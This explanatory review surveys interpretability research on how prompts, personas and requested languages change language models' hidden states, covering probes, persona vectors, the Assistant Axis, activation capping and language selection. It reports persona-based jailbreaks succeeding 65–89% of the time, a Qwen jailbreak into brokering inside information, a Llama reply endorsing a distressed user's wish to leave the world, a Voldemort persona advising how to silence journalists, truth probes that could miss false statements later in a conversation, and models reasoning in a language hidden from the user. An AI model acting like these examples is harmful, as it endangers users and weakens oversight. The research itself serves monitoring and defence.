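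Measuring only the final prompt token also misses what happens during the reply. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) gave models the same reply with and without an instruction before it, and subtracted the hidden states token by token. The instruction changed some positions strongly and others hardly at all. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states instead of changing the prompt. It usually adds the same amount at every position, and this constant shift reproduces a prompt's effect poorly, even if its direction is right.

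### Reworded instructions

If a map captures the request rather than its exact wording, it should also work when the request is phrased differently. In two of their experiments, Cheng and Kriegeskorte wrote three paraphrases of the second prompt. They fitted each map using the states from a paraphrase, then tested on new texts how well it predicted the states from the original wording.

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct read the stories, these maps did almost as well as maps fitted on the original wording, except in the earliest layers. When LLaVA-OneVision judged the style of images, they came close only in the deeper layers. Both results suggest that the models represent the wording in early layers and something closer to the request in later ones.

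This is consistent with Liu and Chu's finding that the gap between prompts with the same meaning grows with depth. The score here is relative to the change from one task to another, which also grows with depth, so the gap between paraphrases can increase while becoming a smaller part of the total.

The maps depended more on the texts. When the researchers fitted them on the emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, translation explained much less in the deeper layers. Maps fitted on the passages transferred better to the stories. So part of the shift an instruction causes is specific to the kind of text that follows it.

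### Changes over a conversation

Many methods for reading a model's state assume that a concept has a fixed direction. To fit such a readout, called a probe, researchers collect hidden states for true and false answers and find a vector $w$ that separates them. The probe's score for a new state $x$ is $\phi(x) = w \cdot x + k$, where $k$ is a constant. A high score suggests that the model represents the answer as factual.

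Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a factuality direction keeps its meaning as the context grows. They gave Google's open model Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, half with "yes" as the factual answer, and recorded the hidden state with each possible answer in place. Their margin adds up the difference between the scores of the factual answer $a_i^+$ and the other answer $a_i^-$:

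$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

A positive margin means the factual answers score higher overall. As a first test, the researchers added a short exchange that declared it "opposite day" and gave two wrong answers as examples. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin turned negative. The direction may have tracked the answer the context called for, which is normally the true one, so the researchers fitted a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts to identify factual answers in either.

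They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma's accuracy afterwards depended on the subject:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
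| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's subject became negative. The chakras result is easier to interpret than the one about a model's consciousness, because people can reasonably dispute which answers about consciousness are factual.

A common shift could not have caused this reversal, because it would add $w \cdot s$ to the scores of both answers and cancel out of the margin, just as it cancels out of the distances between texts. The conversation must have changed how the two answers differ, and only for some questions.

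Several variations suggest that the model's role in a conversation matters more than the conversation's subject. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was being argued. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. A final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras restored part of the margin. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play rather than a loss of knowledge. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a related study of three model families, found that persistent behaviour over a conversation is associated with consistency between successive hidden states.

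A direction can also turn without role-play. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, subtracted the state before a false completion from the state before a true one, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, and measured the angle between the two differences. In four models, the angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers, where truth is hard to detect. It was smallest in the middle layers but never reached zero. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it.

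Playing a character does not always have such a large effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures. The model adopted the requested identity in every test, but in its internal state, false claims that the figure would have believed still scored close to other false claims. The two studies may disagree partly because Sturgeon and colleagues measured the state over a statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues measured it over the model's own answer.

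A score from a fixed direction is therefore hard to interpret in a context unlike those used to fit the direction. A monitor for false statements could miss one late in a conversation that it would have flagged at the start. The effect of steering can also change with context. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras in an empty context, but less likely to do so after the chakras conversation. The effect did not reverse for the consciousness questions.

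A model may still represent the truth when a probe's score reverses. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe fitted only where models answer truthfully may follow the answer that the context calls for, while one fitted on both truthful and deceptive contexts can still recover the truth. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and recorded their main results after the answer was in place, so they could not establish whether the reversed representation caused the model's wrong answers.

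## What a persona request changes

A user who writes "You are a pirate captain" is asking a chat model to speak as a different character from the one its developer trained it to play. Models can do this because they learn to continue text in many voices before they learn to favour one.

### How one voice becomes the default

Language models are first pre-trained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text from books, websites and forums. Predicting what a person in a text will say next is easier with some idea of who that person is. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) therefore compares the resulting base model to an author who has to understand the psychology of every character in a story.

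A base model has no default character. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* (2026), a base model given the input "What's the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because similar questions often appear together in its training text. It is more likely to answer if the input labels the question as a user's and ends with a label for an assistant's reply.

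Developers make this behaviour reliable with further training, called post-training. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a base model on chats people had written. It then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's replies, and trained the model to produce replies like the ones they preferred. Researchers call the resulting character the Assistant. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mainly selects and refines one of the characters a model learned in pre-training, though they are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour this explains. If they are right, "You are a pirate captain" is evidence about who is speaking, and the model predicts the reply such a speaker would give.

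### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find the change inside a model when it takes on a trait, such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) or a tendency to make things up. To get a pirate vector by this method, researchers would write some system messages that ask for a pirate and others that ask for the opposite, such as a plain-spoken assistant. The model answers the same questions under both. A second model scores the replies, and the researchers discard any that fail to show the character they asked for. They then average the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens of the remaining replies, and subtract one average from the other:

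$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Here $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average for the pirate replies and $\bar{h}^{-}$ is the average for the others. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 20 questions with five phrasings of each request. Averaging over them should cancel most of what is specific to one phrasing or question. The result leaves out any effect of the request that varies from one question to the next, as does the translation in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments.

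The two sets of replies also contain different words. A hidden state over "Arrr" would differ from one over "Certainly" whatever the system message was, so the vector mixes the effect of the request with the effect of the text the model wrote in response. In a steering test, Anthropic's researchers added the evil vector to the hidden states of two small chat models, and the models started to describe unethical acts. Adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user. The researchers also measured the evil vector's strength before the reply began, under system messages that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it. This measurement predicted how evil the reply would be, so the vector reflects more than the words the model has already written. It may still partly reflect the wording of the system message.

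Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when these vectors appear during training. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published copies from many stages of pre-training. Because a base model does not reliably follow system messages, the researchers described a character named Alex in the third person and let the model continue. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pre-training, and vectors from very early copies still steered the finished chat model. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pre-training, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The evil vector reached full strength early, while the humour vector barely worked by the end. The results support the view that post-training draws on characters a model already has, at least for the four traits in the study.

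### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector describes one trait or character at a time. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped hundreds of characters together to see where the Assistant sits among them. They tested 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and pirate, on three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each role had five system messages, and the models answered 240 questions under each one, for 1,200 responses per role. A judge model sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play and no role-play. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer hidden states over the response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

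They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 of these components accounted for 70% of the variance among roles. That is a small number of components for vectors with thousands of entries, but the 70% covers only differences between roles. In 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the persona components accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in hidden states. Most of the rest probably reflects what the responses were about and how they were phrased.

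The first component had characters such as the bard and the ghost at one end, and the evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. A role's loading is its cosine similarity with the component. These loadings correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models, so the roles had almost the same positions along this component in all three models, which came from different companies. The models were less similar on later components. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.56, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to theirs. Some of the similarity may come from the shared list of roles and instructions, which the researchers wrote with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.

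The default Assistant lay almost at the end of the first component. If 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, it was only 0.03 from one end, while on the next nine components it was at least 0.27 from either. The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average state of the default Assistant minus the average of the full role-play vectors:

$$v_{\text{axis}} = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

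The pirate was one of the five roles least similar to Qwen's default, along with the poet, comedian, leviathan and eldritch being. Asking Qwen to play a pirate captain should therefore move it much further from its default than asking it to play a moderator or an interpreter, two of the most similar roles.

Lu and colleagues steered the models along the axis to test whether it affects behaviour. They picked 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually played while still describing themselves as an AI. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to stop describing themselves that way. When asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own, but under steering it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while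 Gemma invented nonhuman ones more often. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, which suggests that the far end of the axis is a mixture of many characters rather than any particular one.

The researchers tried 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, each of which assigned the model a character likely to help with a harmful request. Without steering, 65% to 89% of them succeeded, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question with no character assigned. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the jailbreaks' success rate considerably, mostly because the models redirected the conversation to something harmless rather than refusing.

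The axis also affects base models. When Lu and colleagues used it to steer base versions of Gemma and Llama, the models completed "My job is to" with more mentions of therapists and consultants and fewer of religious callings. The Assistant seems to be built partly from helpful human characters, with associations such as being an AI added later.

### Drift away from the Assistant

A model can also drift from its default persona without being asked to adopt another. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with other models playing the users, and measured where each reply fell on the axis. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted towards the other end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

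The user's latest message was the best predictor of how close a reply was to the Assistant persona. A numerical summary of the message's meaning explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved from the previous reply. The models stayed near the Assistant when users asked practical questions or requested edits, and moved away when users shared painful feelings, asked for writing in a particular voice or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one conversation, a jailbreak turned Qwen into a broker of inside information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to the Assistant's range and refused the next harmful question about half the time.

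The position on the axis is harder to interpret when it is measured over the user's messages. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Qwen 3 32B processed a conversation in which it had come to call itself Aura. Holding the model near the Assistant end while it wrote its replies left the readings over the user's messages almost unchanged. Over those messages, the axis may describe the user rather than the character the model is playing, so a monitor that averages over the whole conversation could mix the two.

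### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis to limit drift with a method they call activation capping. It changes a hidden state only if the state lies too far from the Assistant end:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

With $v$ scaled to length 1, $h \cdot v$ is the state's position on the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ were 10, for example, a state at position 7 would move up by 3, and a state at position 12 would not move. The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of positions across their role-play and default responses, which is close to the Assistant's average. They applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

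Capping reduced harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used results on these tests to choose the layers and the threshold, so the method might do slightly worse on new prompts. They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, Llama's original reply endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its reply identified signs of a crisis and suggested contact with other people. The users in these conversations were simulated, and none of the models was among the most capable at the time.

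A cap also depends on the language in which researchers calibrate it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. In all 30 other languages, the model's default state lay below the English threshold, so a cap calibrated in English would alter even ordinary replies in those languages.

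### Why an assigned persona fades

An assigned persona can also weaken during a conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the first well-known explanation in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with its own system message, talk to each other for eight rounds. They used "persona" broadly, to include instructions such as always replying in French. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and scored the answer. Across 200 pairs of personas, the model gradually stopped following its own system message and began to follow the other copy's.

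Li and colleagues suspected that the drift came from attention decay, a fall in the share of attention that goes to the system message as the conversation grows. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, this share stayed roughly constant during each reply and dropped sharply between turns. They acknowledged that this showed only that drift and decay occur together. They tested a remedy, split-softmax, which raises the system message's share $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to compensate. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. This kept the persona more stable, with some loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test. The remedy's success is weak evidence for the explanation, because extra attention could strengthen an instruction whatever had caused it to fade.

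Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the idea more directly by appending the same human-written text to two different prompts and measuring the difference between the hidden states along that text. The difference after $t$ tokens was roughly proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models beyond their first layers. At $\alpha = 0.6$, making the text ten times longer reduces the difference to about a quarter. Xiang agrees with Li and colleagues that the prompt's influence is diluted as attention is spread over more tokens, but found that attention weights alone are a misleading measure of that influence because of attention sinks.

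In a real conversation, the model's earlier replies can also preserve the persona. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an agent called Paul, based on Claude Opus 4.5, that had begun to refer to Paul as someone else. A software fault had sent Paul's instructions with only the first message of each session. With the instructions included on every turn, the agent never broke character in 46 test attempts. Without them, it broke character in 37 of 40 sessions when the preceding messages were automated status checks, but in none of 20 when they were a conversation with a person that was full of details about Paul.

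How fast a persona fades depends on what users ask for as well as on the length of the conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. The models became less faithful to their characters and behaved more as they did with no persona, even though the longest conversations fitted well within their context windows. They lost the character more when users asked for help with tasks, such as recipes and travel plans, than when users interviewed the character. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that practical requests pull a model towards the Assistant. Attention decay is therefore best seen as one cause of drift, alongside the subject of the conversation and the text the model has already written.

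### Voice and conduct

A model that talks like a pirate may or may not behave like one. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Personascope*, measured the two separately. Their score for persona-adoption depth combines tests of identity, such as whether the model still claims to be the character when told to step out of it. Their score for value drift covers conduct, mostly whether the model helps with harmful requests and how it answers moral questions. Both run from 0 to 1. They turned GPT-4.1 into Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in several ways:

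| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Extra training, active only when a marker appears in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Extra training, always active | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System message with an instruction to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System message with only "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

All four main versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused, while the one with the full system message recommended turning the public against them. The prompts in the last two rows differ by little more than a request to speak and answer in character, but value drift was more than three times as high with that request. Three rewordings that kept such a request scored between 0.56 and 0.66. "You are a pirate captain" also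 states an identity without such a request, so it may affect a model's voice more than its conduct, though Berczi and colleagues made this comparison with only one character and one model.

Spiral, a mystical character that a short prompt can bring out in GPT-4o, was the clearest case of a persona changing how a model talks but not how it behaves. Its adoption score was 0.81, but it refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 out of 100 on one test of its values. Models also differ in how readily they take on a role. With the full Voldemort system message, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 for adoption and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35.

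Value drift measures only movement towards harm, so a persona with a low score may still have changed the model's output in other ways. Marie Curie, another of the characters, scored near zero partly because she is a cooperative character to begin with. A pirate who gave different opinions about trade or risk could also score near zero. Most of the results come from eight samples per question, and the wording of the questions affected the scores. On one test of identity, a leading question gave a score of 0.80 and an open one gave 0.

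A model's position on the Assistant Axis cannot show whether a persona has changed its conduct or only its voice. Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen a role, measured its position on the axis and then asked a harmful question. Qwen tended to give more harmful answers when it was further from the Assistant, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

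### The same trait under different personas

Researchers usually extract trait vectors from a model in its default persona, then use them whatever persona it adopts. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) tests this practice by extracting the vectors again under different personas. The vector for a given trait, such as assertiveness, varied with the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits. They were also associated with differences in how well steering and probes worked. A probe fitted to the default Assistant persona may therefore become less reliable when the model plays a pirate.

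Some directions still work when the persona changes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks. They fitted a probe to predict the model's preferences from its hidden states, using only the Assistant persona, then tested it on other personas. An evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, yet the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's actual preferences. That correlation is weak, but a probe that only tracked the Assistant's preferences would have produced a negative one. Steering with the probe's vector gave stronger evidence. Across six personas, adding the vector to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the chance of choosing the first task between about 5% and about 95%, depending on the sign.

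Gilg and colleagues' vector seems to represent what the current character prefers, rather than what is good. Under the Assistant, replies to harmless requests scored higher on it than replies to harmful ones, and under the evil persona the order reversed. Steering open-ended replies with the same vector made the evil persona more evil but did not measurably do so for the Assistant. A persona request can thus reverse the meaning of one internal measurement while leaving another, such as the truth score in Sturgeon and colleagues' role-play tests, nearly unchanged.

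## How the requested language reaches the output

"Why is the sky blue?" has much the same answer in English and in Spanish, but the two answers share almost no tokens. Each step of a Spanish reply requires both the right idea and the Spanish word for it. The words "light" and "luz" are separate items in the model's vocabulary, so when the next word should mean "light", "luz" has to get the higher logit. The finished reply does not show whether the idea or the language came first, so researchers look at the model's intermediate layers.

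### English in the middle layers

The logit lens is a method that reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. A model normally multiplies only its final hidden state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Hidden states have the same length in every layer, so the same calculation also works at an earlier layer $l$:

$$p^{\,l} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(x^{l})\right)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies just before its output. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped after layer $l$.

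Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama-2, a family of models trained on about 90% English text. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left its translation blank. For about the first half of the layers, the lens gave almost no probability to the correct Chinese character or to the English word "flower". Around the middle, "flower" became likely, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese character overtook it later and rose sharply in the last five layers. The pattern was similar in all three model sizes.

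Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of such a model represent concepts in a form that belongs to no language but is closer to English than to others. Another popular interpretation is that the model thinks in English and translates at the end. The lens can't easily distinguish between these possibilities because it can only express a hidden state as words from the vocabulary. It also works badly on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

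English is less dominant in some newer models. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models translate single words from three languages into 36. Of the correct answers that the lens found before the last few layers, 48.5% were in English for Llama 3.1 and 30.7% for Aya-23, which its developers tuned for 23 languages. Most of the others were in widely used languages. For each model, more than 91% of the words it translated correctly had already appeared in earlier layers as correct translations into a language other than the target. This suggests that the models compute a word's meaning before expressing it in the target language, but the lens only reads hidden states, and showing what those states cause requires an intervention.

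### Separating language from content

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching to find when each kind of information takes effect. Their main model was Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. Each prompt gave five example translations, then a sentence to translate, and ended with the name of the target language and a colon. They picked sentences that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another. For example, it might translate a sentence well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to Chinese, even though the sentence meant the same in both source languages.

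They then copied the hidden state at the final colon from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time and only while the model produced the first token of its translation. A better translation could result from the sentence's content or from something all good runs share, such as the target language. To distinguish these, they compared four kinds of donor state. In the table, $h_i$ is the state for sentence $i$ in its good run, $\tilde h_i$ is the state in its bad run, and bars mark averages over all sentences.

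| Donor | State used in the bad run | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | $h_i$ | The same sentence's content, and whatever good runs share |
| Shuffled | $h_j$, with $j \neq i$ | Another sentence's content, and whatever good runs share |
| Mean | $\gamma\,\bar h$, with $\gamma$ restoring the usual length | Only what good runs share |
| Mean difference | $\tilde h_i + (\bar h - \bar{\tilde h})$ | The bad run's own state, shifted by the average difference |

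If all four donors work equally well, their effect does not depend on the sentence. If the matched donor works better than the shuffled one, it must be supplying content.

In six of the comparisons, the target language was English in the good run and another language in the bad run. The researchers scored the output from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a correct English translation. Patching before layer 15 changed the score by less than 2 points, probably because later layers could still get the original language's name from the tokens before the colon. At layer 16, all four donors raised the score by 28 to 32 points, and 68% to 94% of the outputs switched to English. The shuffled donor did as well as the matched one. Using the same vector for every sentence was therefore enough to change the language.

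To isolate content, the researchers compared runs that had the same target language. The matched donor's advantage over the shuffled one rose from 0.43 points at layer 16 to 4.43 at layer 17. The result was clearer on multiple-choice reading questions that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Accuracy with the matched donor rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the shuffled and mean donors stayed near 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

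When the good run's target was a language other than English, the switch usually came later, at layers 22 to 24, and succeeded less often. At best, patching changed 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, but only 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The estimate of layer 24 for closely related languages rests on few successful switches, but the logit lens supports it. In translations from English to Russian, Cyrillic tokens had a combined probability of at most 0.10 up to layer 23, then 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33.

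Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model starts from a default English signal, adds the content one layer later and settles on a specific other language only near the end. The lens also showed English on the way to Norwegian: common English words had a combined probability of 0.01 at layer 16, 0.47 at layer 22 and 0.03 at layer 33. The source sentences in that test were in English, which may have contributed. Two other models went through the stages in the same order:

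| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific non-English target | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The boundaries were less sharp in Llama, where the English effect built up over layers 10 to 13.

All three are base models, and the study covers only translation and reading questions. The researchers patched one layer at a time and only at the last prompt token, so they could have missed information held at other positions or spread over several layers. Their prompts also named the target language just before the end. In "Answer in Spanish. Why is the sky blue?", the request comes before the question, and a chat model might combine the two at different layers. The study did not test Spanish, which might behave more like English than like Russian, because the researchers describe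 the early signal as favouring English and other widely used languages in Latin script.

### Features that carry a language

Other research looks for parts of a model's computation that are specific to one language. A hidden state mixes many kinds of information, so researchers train a second network to describe it as a sum of directions called features, only a few of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder does this for the hidden state at one layer. A cross-layer transcoder instead imitates the model's feed-forward networks. Each of its features reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and later ones, which makes it easier to trace how one feature affects another.

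Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 20% to 90%, and another model learned from the other four languages alone. For each feature, the researchers measured how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

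$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{\ell=1}^{5} p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the share of the feature's activity in language $\ell$. The score is 0 for a feature that responds to only one language, about 0.43 for one that responds equally to two, and 1 for one that responds equally to all five. The average score was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model that the researchers had not trained, also had this pattern, but models with only four layers did not.

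Shared middle layers therefore don't depend on English. The English default in Gemma and Llama more likely comes from their training data than from the transformer design. Qian and Scherrer could not test this because they had no comparable model trained without English. In the small models, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English in training rose.

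In the late layers, Harrasse and colleagues found a few features for each language that were active on 50% to 100% of its tokens. To change the output language, they set one language's features to zero and added another's, at the strength recorded on a translated prompt. This moved the correct word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking of next tokens, but making it the top choice usually required stronger changes or changes to more features. Dominant languages had fewer of these features, which would make sense if English is the default and other languages need an extra signal to replace it.

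Both studies find that processing is shared across languages in the middle layers and that a particular language is selected later, but their results on sparse features differ. Qian and Scherrer used sparse autoencoders to remove the original language's features, add those of English, or do both. Only 0% to 5% of outputs were then in English, the same as with no intervention, compared with 76% to 97% for the matched, mean and mean-difference donors. The 50 most relevant features captured 80% of the difference between the two sets of states at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15, where the switch to English begins. At layers 24 and 25, they captured 91% to 95% of the difference between closely related languages, but changing them did not switch the output language, and even the complete donor state switched it in only 6% to 7% of cases.

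Both results could be right because the experiments differ. Harrasse and colleagues changed late-layer features in much smaller models and counted a word's rise in the ranking as an effect, whereas Qian and Scherrer counted only a change in the language of the whole translation. The quality of the features matters too. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English text represent other languages' features weakly or lose them. Qian and Scherrer's autoencoders reproduced Gemma's hidden states with 90% to 96% fidelity, but Qwen's with only 45% to 73%, so the failure to switch Qwen's language with sparse features is weaker evidence. For Llama, fidelity was too low to run the test. Language features can influence the output, but it remains unclear whether a small set of them controls it.

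### Replies in the wrong language

If a model finds the idea first and puts it into the target language later, it can find the right idea and still translate it wrongly. Bafna and colleagues counted how often a wrong translation had been correct, in some language, at an earlier layer. These cases made up more than half of all errors for 78% of language pairs in Llama 3.1 and 65% in Aya-23. They were most common for target languages with little training data, such as Marathi.

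The output can also be a good answer in the wrong language. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, tested this with prompts in 15 languages. Some prompts expected a reply in their own language. Others were in English and asked for a reply in another language, as "Answer in Spanish" does. A reply passed only if every line was in the right language:

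| Model | Same language as the prompt | Another language requested in English | Spanish requested | Korean requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% | 61.1% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% | 90.4% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% | 95.8% | 92.4% |

Llama 3 tended to reply in English. These models are now old, but the improvement within a few months shows how much training matters. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap between the 8-billion-parameter versions and finds that instruction tuning in several languages brings Llama 3 to near-perfect scores as well.

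Newer models that reason in writing before they answer can still stop using the requested language when a problem is hard. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told models to reason and answer in a given language on mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty. When told to use Bengali, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave 98.1% of its answers in Bengali on the easiest problems and 0.5% at the next level. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%, even though the problems were harder. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7% as the model stopped using the language. The model probably solved more problems because it switched to a language it handled better.

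Other models answer in the requested language but reason in another, which a user who reads only the answer would not notice. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic when told to, but in all eight languages tested, at least 90% of its answers to the hardest problems were in the requested language. On one multilingual test in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B answered in the target language 89% to 98% of the time but reasoned in English 92% to 100% of the time.

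Naming two languages in one instruction can make a model reply in the wrong one. *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (Kang and Kim, 2025) found that four models normally replied in the language of the question 97% to 100% of the time. When told to think in Chinese and answer an English question in English, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite replied in English only 27.5% of the time. The other three models almost always replied in English when given the same instruction, and Gemini did so more than 99% of the time when told to think in Korean or Arabic instead.

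### Prompts that mix languages

Many prompts contain more than one language without specifying which one the reply should use. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3-32B questions in several languages, first with instructions in the same language and then with instructions in English. On three tests, the share of replies in the question's language fell from 45–81% to 7–11%. Accuracy rose on one test and fell on the other two, by much less than this share.

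The logit lens showed that English dominated Qwen's layers until about layer 55 of 64. When the instructions were in English, the question's language did not recover after that point. Retraining only the last two layers raised the share of replies in the question's language to at least 98% on all three tests, while retraining randomly chosen layers ruined the model's accuracy. This is further evidence that the late layers control the output language.

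However, some of the English replies may have been reasonable. In *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), human annotators generally expected questions about a text to be answered in the language of the instruction, and edited texts to stay in their own language. The researchers tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and three open models on prompts that mixed Korean and English. The models replied in the expected language 61% to 86% of the time when the prompt used the grammar of one language with a few phrases from the other, and 58% to 68% of the time when the instruction and the text were in different languages. Every model came close to 100% when the prompt explicitly requested a language, but only 45 of 335 real mixed-language conversations contained such a request.

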